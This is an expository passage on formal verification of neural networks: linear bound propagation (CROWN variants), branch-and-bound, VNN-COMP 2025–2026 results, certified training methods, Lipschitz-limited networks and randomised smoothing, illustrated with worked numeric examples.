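CROWN, a method from 2018, replaces each unstable neuron with two straight lines that enclose it. If the input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over this range. For the second neuron it is (x + 0.7)/7, exactly what remained of the mixed-integer encoding.

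CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with a line until only the network's inputs remain. To find a lower bound, it uses the upper line where a neuron has a negative coefficient and the lower line where the coefficient is positive. In the two-neuron network this gives

m(x) ≥ 0.5 + 0.5·(x + 1) − 6.5·(x + 0.7)/7 = 0.35 − (3/7)·x

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0.7, where it equals 0.05, so the margin is positive throughout the ball, which proves the network robust there. Unlike the intervals, this formula retains the dependence on x, so the rise of the first neuron offsets part of the rise of the second. The bound equals the true minimum because the upper line touches the ReLU at both ends of the range and the worst input is at one of them.

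In a deeper network, CROWN needs limits l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw its lines. Tighter limits leave fewer neurons unstable and bring the remaining lines closer together. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how a program therefore runs a separate backward pass for each layer that still has unstable neurons. The program also treats the difference between two class scores as one extra linear layer, so that it can bound the difference directly. Bounding the scores separately and then subtracting would treat them as independent, as interval arithmetic does.

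The slope α did not matter in the proof above, but it would if an engineer wanted to show that the margin never exceeds 1.3. An upper bound on the margin needs the lower line for the second neuron:

m(x) ≤ 1 + 0.5x − 6.5·α·(x − 0.5)

With α = 0 the upper bound over the ball is 1.35, which is too loose, and with α = 1 it is 8.45. With α = 1/13 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.25, the true maximum. α-CROWN searches for such slopes by projected gradient descent, clipping each α to [0, 1].

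Every α in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so if the gradient search stops early or gets stuck, the bound may be looser but is still valid. Gradient search doesn't have this advantage when it is used in an attack.

Intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN are sound, meaning they never prove a false property, but incomplete, because they can fail to decide whether a property holds. Some other verifiers enclose the possible outputs in geometric shapes such as zonotopes, which are symmetrical solids with flat faces. These verifiers have the same trade-off between speed and tightness.

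### A limit on treating neurons separately

Better slopes cannot always rescue a proof. Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the margin

m(x₁, x₂) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If both neurons are active, their outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, its output is at most 2. So the margin is never below 0.5.

Each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so its upper line is 1 + z/2. The two lines add up to 2 + x₁, which is at most 3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. More computation cannot improve this bound. The limits −2 and 2 are already exact, no lower straight line stays above the ReLU between them, and α has no effect because both neurons have negative coefficients. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons output 1, but the relaxation allows 1.5 for each.

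Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. A constraint on both outputs together gets past it. In this example

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 + x₁

holds for all allowed inputs and gives the exact minimum of 0.5. Finding such joint constraints for every group of neurons is expensive, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a small subset of neurons that seem to cause the most looseness. With this addition, Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks than before, and its running time fell by 17%.

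### Branch-and-bound

The more common remedy, branch-and-bound, divides the problem. It first tries to prove the property with a fast relaxation. If the lower bound is negative, it picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. The neuron is linear in each, so the relaxation tends to be tighter. The program repeats this for every subproblem it cannot yet prove. Once every subproblem has a positive lower bound, the property is proved, because together the subproblems cover every input.

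In the network with two inputs, splitting on the first neuron proves the property for the inactive half, where the bound rises to 0.5. The bound for the active half remains at −0.5. Splitting that half on the second neuron gives a bound of 0.5 in both parts and completes the proof.

The two-neuron network with ε = 0.7 does not need a split, but a split gives a simple check on the earlier result. The second neuron changes state at x = 0.5, so the two subproblems cover the same stretches as the argument about slopes, with minimum margins of 0.65 and 0.05. The overall minimum is exactly 0.05, the same as with linear relaxation. Plain interval arithmetic still fails after this split. On the part from 0.5 to 0.7 it gives 0.5 + 0.5·1.5 − 6.5·0.2 = −0.05, because it again allows x to differ between the two neurons. It would succeed if this part were also split at 0.6 and 0.65.

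Those extra cuts divide the input range without regard to the neurons' states. This works well for control systems with few inputs, but halving the range of each of 784 pixels would create 2^784 boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore mostly split on neurons.

A split on a neuron also restricts the inputs, and a simple relaxation can overlook that. Suppose a verifier wants the largest margin in the part where the second neuron is inactive. The formula 1 + 0.5x reaches 1.35 at x = 0.7, but the neuron is active there. β-CROWN adds a multiple of the restriction to the bound:

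m(x) ≤ 1 + 0.5x + β·(0.5 − x)

The added term is never negative where x ≤ 0.5, so the bound is valid for every β ≥ 0. At β = 0.5, the bound equals 1.25, the true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN improves α and β together by gradient steps. It does not have to solve a linear program for each subproblem, and a graphics processor (GPU) can process thousands of subproblems at once.

Once every neuron's state is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, and a linear program decides it exactly. Branch-and-bound is therefore complete in principle, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Most proofs finish long before every neuron is fixed. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 subproblems for α,β-CROWN on five networks.

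They also noticed that the lower bound usually rises with each split along a branch, so testing every subproblem wastes time. Their method fixes several neurons at once, going deeper each time until the proof succeeds, and then searches backwards for the shallowest subproblem it can prove. Across 500 queries, this reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%. However, the bound can fall because α-CROWN chooses new slopes after each split. On one MNIST network, it never fell along only 72% of branches.

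### Finding counterexamples first

A verifier can waste hours trying to prove a false property, while one run of the network is enough to confirm a counterexample. Many verifiers therefore start with PGD or a similar attack, and compute bounds only if the attack finds no counterexample. Some run the attack and the proof in parallel.

A baseline program called SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if none of them decides the query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples in the main part of this annual contest, 85% as many as the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. The 85% figure overstates how well PGD performs, because both programs found 662 counterexamples on a single benchmark. On the other benchmarks,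 SuperSimple found 66% as many as the winner.

One benchmark hides counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them. SuperSimple found none of these, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

Bounds can also lead directly to a violation. In the two-neuron network with ε = 1, PGD from the centre missed the counterexample at x = 1, but the relaxed margin for this ball, 0.5 − 1.125·(x + 1), is smallest at that point. This is possible because the relaxation covers the whole ball, while the gradient at 0 depends only on the network's behaviour near 0.

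### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The proof, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit to the paper that introduced Reluplex, translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into networks. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

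A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, because a ReLU network can encode the clauses of a 3-SAT problem. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, so a sum of such neurons counts the failed clauses. The inputs may take any value between 0 and 1, but the expression ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. Adding up this expression for every variable, which takes two more neurons per variable, gives a second total that is zero only when every input is 0 or 1. An input that makes both totals zero exists exactly when the clauses have a solution.

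Unless P = NP, no complete verifier can decide every query in polynomial time. Sound but incomplete methods such as CROWN avoid this limit because they may return "unknown". A counterexample to robustness is always short and easy to check, but no known method produces a short proof of robustness for every robust network.

The theorem covers the worst case and does not determine how hard a particular network is to verify. The competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four verifiers solved all of them. Difficulty depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. If only k neurons are unstable, the verifier has at most 2^k combinations to consider, and a smaller ball usually makes k smaller.

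Running times still vary widely. In one test that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers. It left 5% of the queries undecided overall, but 14% for one of the networks, even though all six had been trained with methods meant to make proofs easier.

NP-completeness alone does not show that verification takes exponential time. Computer scientists often derived such lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that an AI system from OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. Any lower bound for verification that assumed the hypothesis has therefore lost that support, but NP-completeness does not depend on it.

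### The tools in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all programs on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The best program on each benchmark receives a score of 100, and the others receive proportionate scores.

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for neural network verifiers, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

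The 2026 edition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon in July. α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. The table shows selected results from the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Verifier | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
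| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It combines known techniques with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver.

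The benchmarks cover many sizes and types of network. The next table shows how many queries α,β-CROWN decided on some of them.

| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | convolutional, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
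| TinyImageNet photographs | convolutional, residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| ImageNet photographs | convolutional (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 |

These figures don't measure the share of ordinary images for which a proof exists. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes every image that plain CROWN could verify. Some of the ImageNet queries change only a single pixel, which helps make a very large network look easy to verify.

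The transformers have only two or three layers, and their queries allow input changes of only 1/255, yet they are among the hardest networks in the table. Transformers multiply quantities that depend on the input and apply softmax inside the network, so verifiers need relaxations for these operations as well as for ReLU. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the next-best verifier. That result needs confirmation, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images for which PGD found a counterexample, which makes a false proof hard to expose. Binarised networks restrict weights or activations to −1 and +1. All 36 decisions for them were counterexamples, and no verifier proved any traffic-sign query.

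VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the competition's specification language, can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one, such as the relational properties in the previous section. On a new benchmark about monotonicity in collision-avoidance networks, four verifiers found counterexamples for all 50 queries.

In 2026, LeCates and Wu wrote the first C++ version of α-CROWN, so that verifiers not written in Python can include it more easily. On the benchmarks it supports, its bounds were at least as tight as those of the standard Python version, and it was faster overall.

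Memory is another constraint, because the standard programs keep all of a network's weights and bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two GPUs and reassembled each layer only when the program needed it. This lowered peak memory use by 34% to 39% on wide networks and left every bound unchanged to the last bit. Splitting the computation as well halved peak memory, but the bounds became very loose in deep networks. During branch-and-bound, however, the slopes α took up more memory than the weights, and neither method divides the slopes between GPUs.

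## How many networks that withstand attack can be proved robust, and can training raise the number?

Engineers can test a trained network on random points in each ball, use an attack to search for violations there, or try to prove that none exist. Random tests and attacks can miss a violation, so they tend to make the network look more robust than it is. Verification can make it look less robust, because a verifier can run out of time before proving a property that is true. The real share of robust cases therefore lies between the share that is verified and the share that withstands attack, and these two are often far apart.

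### Random points and attacked points

In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues compared random points with points found by a PGD attack on MNIST. They required that no output of a small convolutional network move by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. The attack took 20 steps from each of 30 random starts. The table gives percentages of the test images.

| Training | Correct | Constraint held at a random point | Constraint held at the attacked point |
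|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30 | 85.64 | 0.49 |
| With DL2 | 96.96 | 98.08 | 92.38 |
| With fuzzy logic | 86.27 | 99.15 | 92.18 |

The attack broke the constraint for all but one image in 200 on the ordinary network, even though that network looks fairly stable on random points. With DL2 training, the constraint held under attack for 92% of images, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Fuzzy logic did about as well under attack, but accuracy fell by 13 points. The other columns have to be read alongside accuracy because a network that returned the same output for every image would satisfy this constraint perfectly.

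For each kind of training, Flinkow and colleagues reported results from the epoch with the best combined test scores among the last ten, which slightly inflates the results. They ran no verifier in this experiment, so 92.38% is only an upper bound.

### Proofs for the same kind of network

A year later, in the study that introduced QLL, Flinkow and colleagues added formal verification. They trained five small networks with each logic, using different random seeds. Each network had two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by a fully connected layer. Vehicle, a specification language, translated the constraints for the verifier Marabou, which had 30 seconds for each image in a random subset of the test set. Across all their experiments, training took less than four days and verification took almost nine.

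Each network was attacked twice, once using the loss function from the logic it was trained with and once using QLL's loss function, which has a nonzero gradient even where the constraint holds.

One constraint required the correct class to score at least 0.7 everywhere in a ball with ε = 0.1. Flinkow and colleagues call this strong classification robustness, but the threshold applies to the raw score, not a probability, so the network may still choose another class with a higher score. The table gives average percentages for MNIST, and its last column is the percentage left after subtracting the proved and undecided cases.

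| Training | Withstood attack with own loss | Withstood attack with QLL's loss | Proved | Undecided | Counterexample found by verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 83.8 |
| DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 46.6 |
| STL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |

DL2's own attack found no violations, while Marabou found one for nearly half of the images. STL and QLL have identical results because this constraint is a single comparison, which both logics translate the same way.

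The other constraint was ordinary classification robustness, with the larger radius ε = 0.2.

| Training | Withstood attack with own loss | Withstood attack with QLL's loss | Proved | Undecided | Counterexample found by verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 63.2 |
| Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 99.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
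| Product | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Yager | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| STL | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 96.0 |
| QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 |

The networks trained with Gödel logic were the most robust when tested with the attack used in their training, but Marabou could not prove robustness in any case. That attack was hardly better than random guessing, since the constraint held at 94.7% of attacked points and 95.3% of random ones. The networks therefore had few violations to learn from during training. Under QLL's attack, they withstood 0.3% of cases, compared with 0.0% for networks trained without any constraint.

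The QLL networks withstood attack less often than those trained with any fuzzy logic, but Marabou proved them robust far more often. The attack on them found counterexamples for 32.3% of the test images, while Marabou found them for 24.0% of its subset. If the subset is typical, the attack would find counterexamples in about 8 of the 30 percentage points of cases that Marabou left undecided. Verification was much easier at half the radius, 0.1, where Marabou proved 88.2% of cases for the QLL networks and left 0.8% undecided.

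The results come from only five networks and vary widely between them. The standard deviation of the verified share is 23.2 points for QLL and 21.6 points for DL2. DL2's average is 10.4%, so one network must have reached about 49% and the other four almost nothing.

Flinkow and colleagues overstate their results when they write that QLL led to substantially more proofs than any other logic on every constraint. It did so on clothing images, where a shoe must never score higher than the correct garment, nor a garment higher than the correct shoe. At ε = 0.1 and with the same setting p = 5, Marabou proved 87.2% of these cases for QLL, 31.0% for DL2 and 25.8% for STL. QLL tied with STL on the threshold constraint above. On photographs of dice, where a network must not report two opposite faces at once, the best settings of QLL and STL reached 82.9% and 82.4%. A stricter dice rule, that the network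 report exactly one face of each opposite pair, was proved for only 14.7% of cases with QLL and 10.6% with STL. The dice test set has only 68 images, so these differences between QLL and STL mean little.

### Missed violations and missing proofs

A network can score higher under attack than under verification because the attack missed real violations or because the verifier failed to prove a property that holds. The 94.7-point gap for the Gödel networks is almost all missed violations. The 6.6-point gap for the QLL networks on the threshold constraint is all undecided cases. The DL2 networks had many of both. An undecided case may satisfy the constraint or violate it, so it counts as neither a failure nor a near-proof.

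A stronger attack exposes missed violations, and engineers can use them to improve training. When a proof is missing, they need a faster verifier or a network that is easier to verify.

Networks that hold up well against strong attacks can be very hard to verify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on a seven-layer convolutional network. After adversarial training with PGD on MNIST, the network classified 93.83% of images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3. A complete verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, proved none of the first ten test images robust. The paper lists the certified accuracy, meaning the share of images that a verifier proves correct throughout the ball, as approximately zero. Ten failures don't establish a figure that low, since a verifier that could prove 26% of images would still fail on all ten about one time in 20. But AutoAttack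 is much stronger than the Gödel attack, so most of the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy probably comes from missing proofs.

Unstable neurons, which can switch state as the input varies within the ball, are a likely cause. Mao and colleagues estimated their number by adding noise to each image 50 times and counting the neurons that switched. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training.

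Casadio and colleagues had earlier found that the property used in training strongly affects how much a verifier can prove. On small fully connected networks that classified images of clothing, the verifier Marabou proved classification robustness for 1.5% of images after ordinary training, 2.0% after training for standard robustness and 34.0% after training for Lipschitz robustness. It proved standard robustness for 65.8% of images after training for that property and for 100% after Lipschitz training. Lipschitz training therefore helped with the weaker properties, even though none of the networks satisfied the Lipschitz constraint on any image.

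### Training on a provable bound

Certified training makes the proof part of the objective. It computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss in each ball and changes the weights to lower that bound. The most common choice is interval bound propagation (IBP), which uses the interval arithmetic from the previous section. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines it, IBP gives sound lower bounds on the differences between the correct class's score and the others. If m_i is the bound for class i, the loss is

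L_IBP = log(1 + Σ_(i≠y) e^(−m_i))

This is the usual classification loss, with each difference in scores replaced by its guaranteed minimum. PGD can only underestimate the worst case and intervals can only overestimate it, so

L_PGD ≤ L_worst ≤ L_IBP

In the two-neuron network with ε = 0.7, PGD from the centre stops at x = −0.7, where the margin is 0.65 and the loss is 0.42. The true smallest margin is 0.05, with a loss of 0.67. The interval bound on the margin is −0.65, which gives a loss of 1.07.

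Training on the bound changes the same network even though it is already robust. Let w be the weight of the second neuron, now 6.5. At x = 0.7 the margin is 1.35 − 0.2w, which is positive for w below 6.75. The interval bound is 0.65 − 0.2w, which is positive only for w below 3.25. IBP therefore lowers w to less than half its original value, after which a single pass of interval arithmetic proves the network robust. Training on PGD's point at −0.7 would not have changed w, because the second neuron is off there.

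At full radius, the intervals in an untrained deep network are so wide that training would hardly make progress. IBP training therefore starts with ε = 0 and raises it gradually. It also uses initial weights that keep the intervals from growing too fast between layers.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

Later methods aim for something between the attack's loss and the interval loss:

- SABR runs PGD and then applies interval bounds to a small box around the point it finds, kept inside the ball.
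- TAPS uses intervals for the early layers of the network and PGD for the rest, so that an overestimate and an underestimate partly cancel.
- MTL-IBP trains on (1 − α)·L_PGD + α·L_IBP, where α sets the weight of the interval loss.

Suppose SABR's PGD search in the two-neuron network reaches x = 0.7, and its box has a tenth of the ball's radius. The box then runs from 0.56 to 0.7. Its interval bound on the margin is −0.02, which gives a loss of 0.70. That is much closer to the true loss of 0.67 than the 1.07 for the whole ball. If the search stops at −0.7 instead, the box around that point contains no violation and gives no reason to change w.

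These losses no longer bound the worst case, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. The final guarantee is unaffected, because it comes from a sound verifier that checks the finished network.

Two methods also train a new network to imitate a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), has the new network imitate the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), attacks the new network and trains it to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, while an interval loss keeps its robustness provable. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target, whereas ordinary adversarial training can always reduce its loss a little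 by widening the margin.

The table compares AD-CERT with the best method for each setting in Mao and colleagues' benchmark. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary training: correct | Mao and colleagues' best: correct / proved | AD-CERT: correct / withstood attack / proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.16 / 98.52 | 99.25 / 98.55 / 98.53 |
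| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 98.85 / 94.64 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.96 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 |

This training almost closes the gap between the number of images that withstand attack and the number that can be proved robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier proved 98% as many images robust as withstood AutoAttack, and even on TinyImageNet it proved about 91% as many. For each of the five teachers, the verifier had proved none of the first ten images robust.

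AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in the comparison, but it leads the next best by at most half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist classified 81.55% of images correctly and was proved robust on 64.60%, so an engineer might reasonably prefer it. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 5.4 points on this benchmark when both use the same teacher and settings, but they had tuned those settings for AD-CERT.

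Uneven tuning has exaggerated progress in this field before. When Mao and colleagues tuned every method equally carefully, IBP improved from 93.10% to 93.80% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and the best newer method improved from 93.62% to 93.95%. More than half of the newer method's apparent advantage had come from less careful tuning of IBP.

### Why a looser bound can train better

Interval arithmetic gives some of the loosest bounds in use, yet the best methods depend on it. This works partly because training adapts the network to the bound, which can then be tight on the trained network even if it is loose on most others. In the two-neuron example, the interval bound was useless at w = 6.5 but sufficient below 3.25.

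Training also needs a bound with a reliable gradient, and tighter relaxations can be worse in this respect. Suppose the margin is 1 + ReLU(z), where z lies between −1 and some u close to 1. A common rule for linear relaxation bounds the ReLU from below by the line 0 if u is below 1, and by the line z if u is above 1. When a tiny change in the weights moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower bound on the margin drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum is still 1. The interval bound stays at 1 throughout, and interval bounds always change continuously with the weights.

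Melis and colleagues write that training with tighter relaxations consistently works worse, but Mao and colleagues' results are more mixed. They tested CROWN-IBP, which tightens the final bound with a linear relaxation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy was 32.59%, below plain IBP's 35.28%. It did better than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 57.11% against 55.99%, and on TinyImageNet, with 22.14% against 19.82%. Of the methods that mix PGD with intervals, only MTL-IBP beat both IBP and CROWN-IBP in all three settings.

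How much interval loss to add depends on the radius. For small radii, Mao and colleagues found that the best networks had the loosest interval bounds, so a little interval loss was enough. They found no such clear pattern for large radii. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed once the interval loss was too weak to keep the network provable.

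### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

SortNet, a non-ReLU network, has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.39%. Its design limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes, so a robustness guarantee follows directly from the margin between the top two scores.

Most networks of this kind use the Euclidean norm. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W meets this condition if the largest singular value of W, the most it can stretch any vector, is at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to ensure this. A penalty can make W approximately orthogonal, and an orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths. A formula can also build W from unrestricted parameters so that the limit always holds,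 such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.

Under this limit, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 times the distance the input moves, so the guaranteed radius from the first section becomes

margin / √2

Certifying the radius 36/255, which many papers use, requires a margin above 0.2. Training must explicitly encourage margins this large, for example by subtracting a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing the loss. Otherwise the certificates are valid but cover only tiny radii.

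A large margin alone is not evidence that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image that a conventional network classifies with a margin of 10.2, yet a change of length 0.07 reaches the decision boundary. A Lipschitz-limited network is guaranteed to keep its classification of the same image under any change shorter than 0.24.

The limit also restricts network design. Stacks of ReLU layers that obey it cannot represent even |x| without making some of its slopes shallower. Networks can avoid this by sorting small groups of values instead of applying ReLU, or by adding each layer's input back to its output. Attention layers must be redesigned to obey any such limit, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

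Prach and Lampert reached 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. This is not comparable with the 65.08% above, at 2/255 under the maximum norm, because each limit allows changes that the other excludes. The Euclidean limit allows a single input to change by 36/255, far more than 2/255, but it excludes changing all 3,072 inputs by 2/255, since that change has Euclidean length 0.43.

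### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier f, however large or irregular. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under the noise, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

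(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The formula holds because averaging over noise smooths out sudden changes: Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed probability is a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever f does.

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a real network, so a program estimates it by sampling, which makes the guarantee statistical. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, one can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62 for σ = 0.25. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation and, if they all agree, increases the radius by about half, to 0.95.

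Unlike testing random points in a ball, this method uses sampling only to estimate the probabilities at one input. The formula then covers every input within the radius, though the result could still be wrong if an unlucky sample gave a bad estimate. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f, so the system has to run the slower smoothed classifier in use. According to Prach and Lampert, this takes several thousand runs of the network for each input.

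### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Training for provable robustness lowers accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point on MNIST. The drop is almost 38 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from 91.27% with ordinary training to 53.69% with AD-CERT.

Melis and colleagues' teacher networks show roughly where this loss of clean accuracy comes from. At 8/255, the teacher classified 73.55% of clean images correctly, so adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 18 points, and making the network's robustness provable lowered it by another 20. At 2/255, the losses were about 3 and 9 points. The teachers withstood AutoAttack somewhat more often than the networks trained from them, so the additional loss did not bring more robustness. It reflects the limits of current bounds and verifiers, and better ones could reduce it.

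Whether robustness itself reduces accuracy is more controversial. Some researchers have constructed problems in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Prach and Lampert reply that classifying photographs is not such a problem, because people do it accurately even when the images are slightly perturbed. Human performance shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training can find one from the available data.

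Prach and Lampert's theorem concerns this difference. In their construction, each input consists of many coin flips, each +1 or −1, and one tiny number. An arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination of coin flips, and the tiny number has the same sign as the label. A classifier can reach perfect accuracy by reading that sign, but an attacker can set the number to zero with a very small change, so a robust classifier must learn the table instead. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 coin flips, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. The examples cover at most 1.2% of them, and no learning method can do much better than guess the rest. Averaged over all possible tables, robust accuracy stays below 51%, although a perfect robust classifier exists for every table.

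Real images have no such table, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same effect in CIFAR-10. They removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation, and a conventional network still reached about 85% accuracy. A robust network cannot rely on such faint signals, because a small perturbation can erase them. When they added back the 16 strongest directions, ordinary accuracy was 86% but robust accuracy was only 35%.

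They also ruled out some other explanations. Lipschitz-limited networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with robustness certificates, so they had enough capacity for that data. One design reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on the loss function. But the networks could not carry robustness over to new images. Doubling the training data raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points, with total computation held constant.

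This evidence supports lack of data as a major cause, at least for Lipschitz-limited networks, but it doesn't rule out that some images are ambiguous. Mao and colleagues found 452 of 10,000 MNIST test images that none of six certified training methods could handle at ε = 0.3. If the methods' errors were independent, there would have been almost no such images. These may be badly written digits, or the six methods may share a weakness.

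More training data may also help, but it may require a lot of computation. In some experiments that Brau and colleagues review, artificially generated images raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. They also cite a CIFAR-10 network that reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimated that reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations.

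## Which properties beyond robustness can gradient search handle, and where does it break down?

The networks in the previous section mostly had to keep their answers steady in small balls around images. Engineers also want guarantees of other kinds, for example that a collision-avoidance system never advises carrying on when another aircraft is close. Such properties have the same form, ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), so projected gradient descent (PGD) can in principle look for violations of them too. But robustness has several features that make the search easy:

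- Each search has a known centre, the training example, whose label applies throughout the ball.
- The ball is convex, and a cheap formula moves a point back into it.
- The precondition does not mention the network, so the region stays put while the weights change.
- There is a single "for all".
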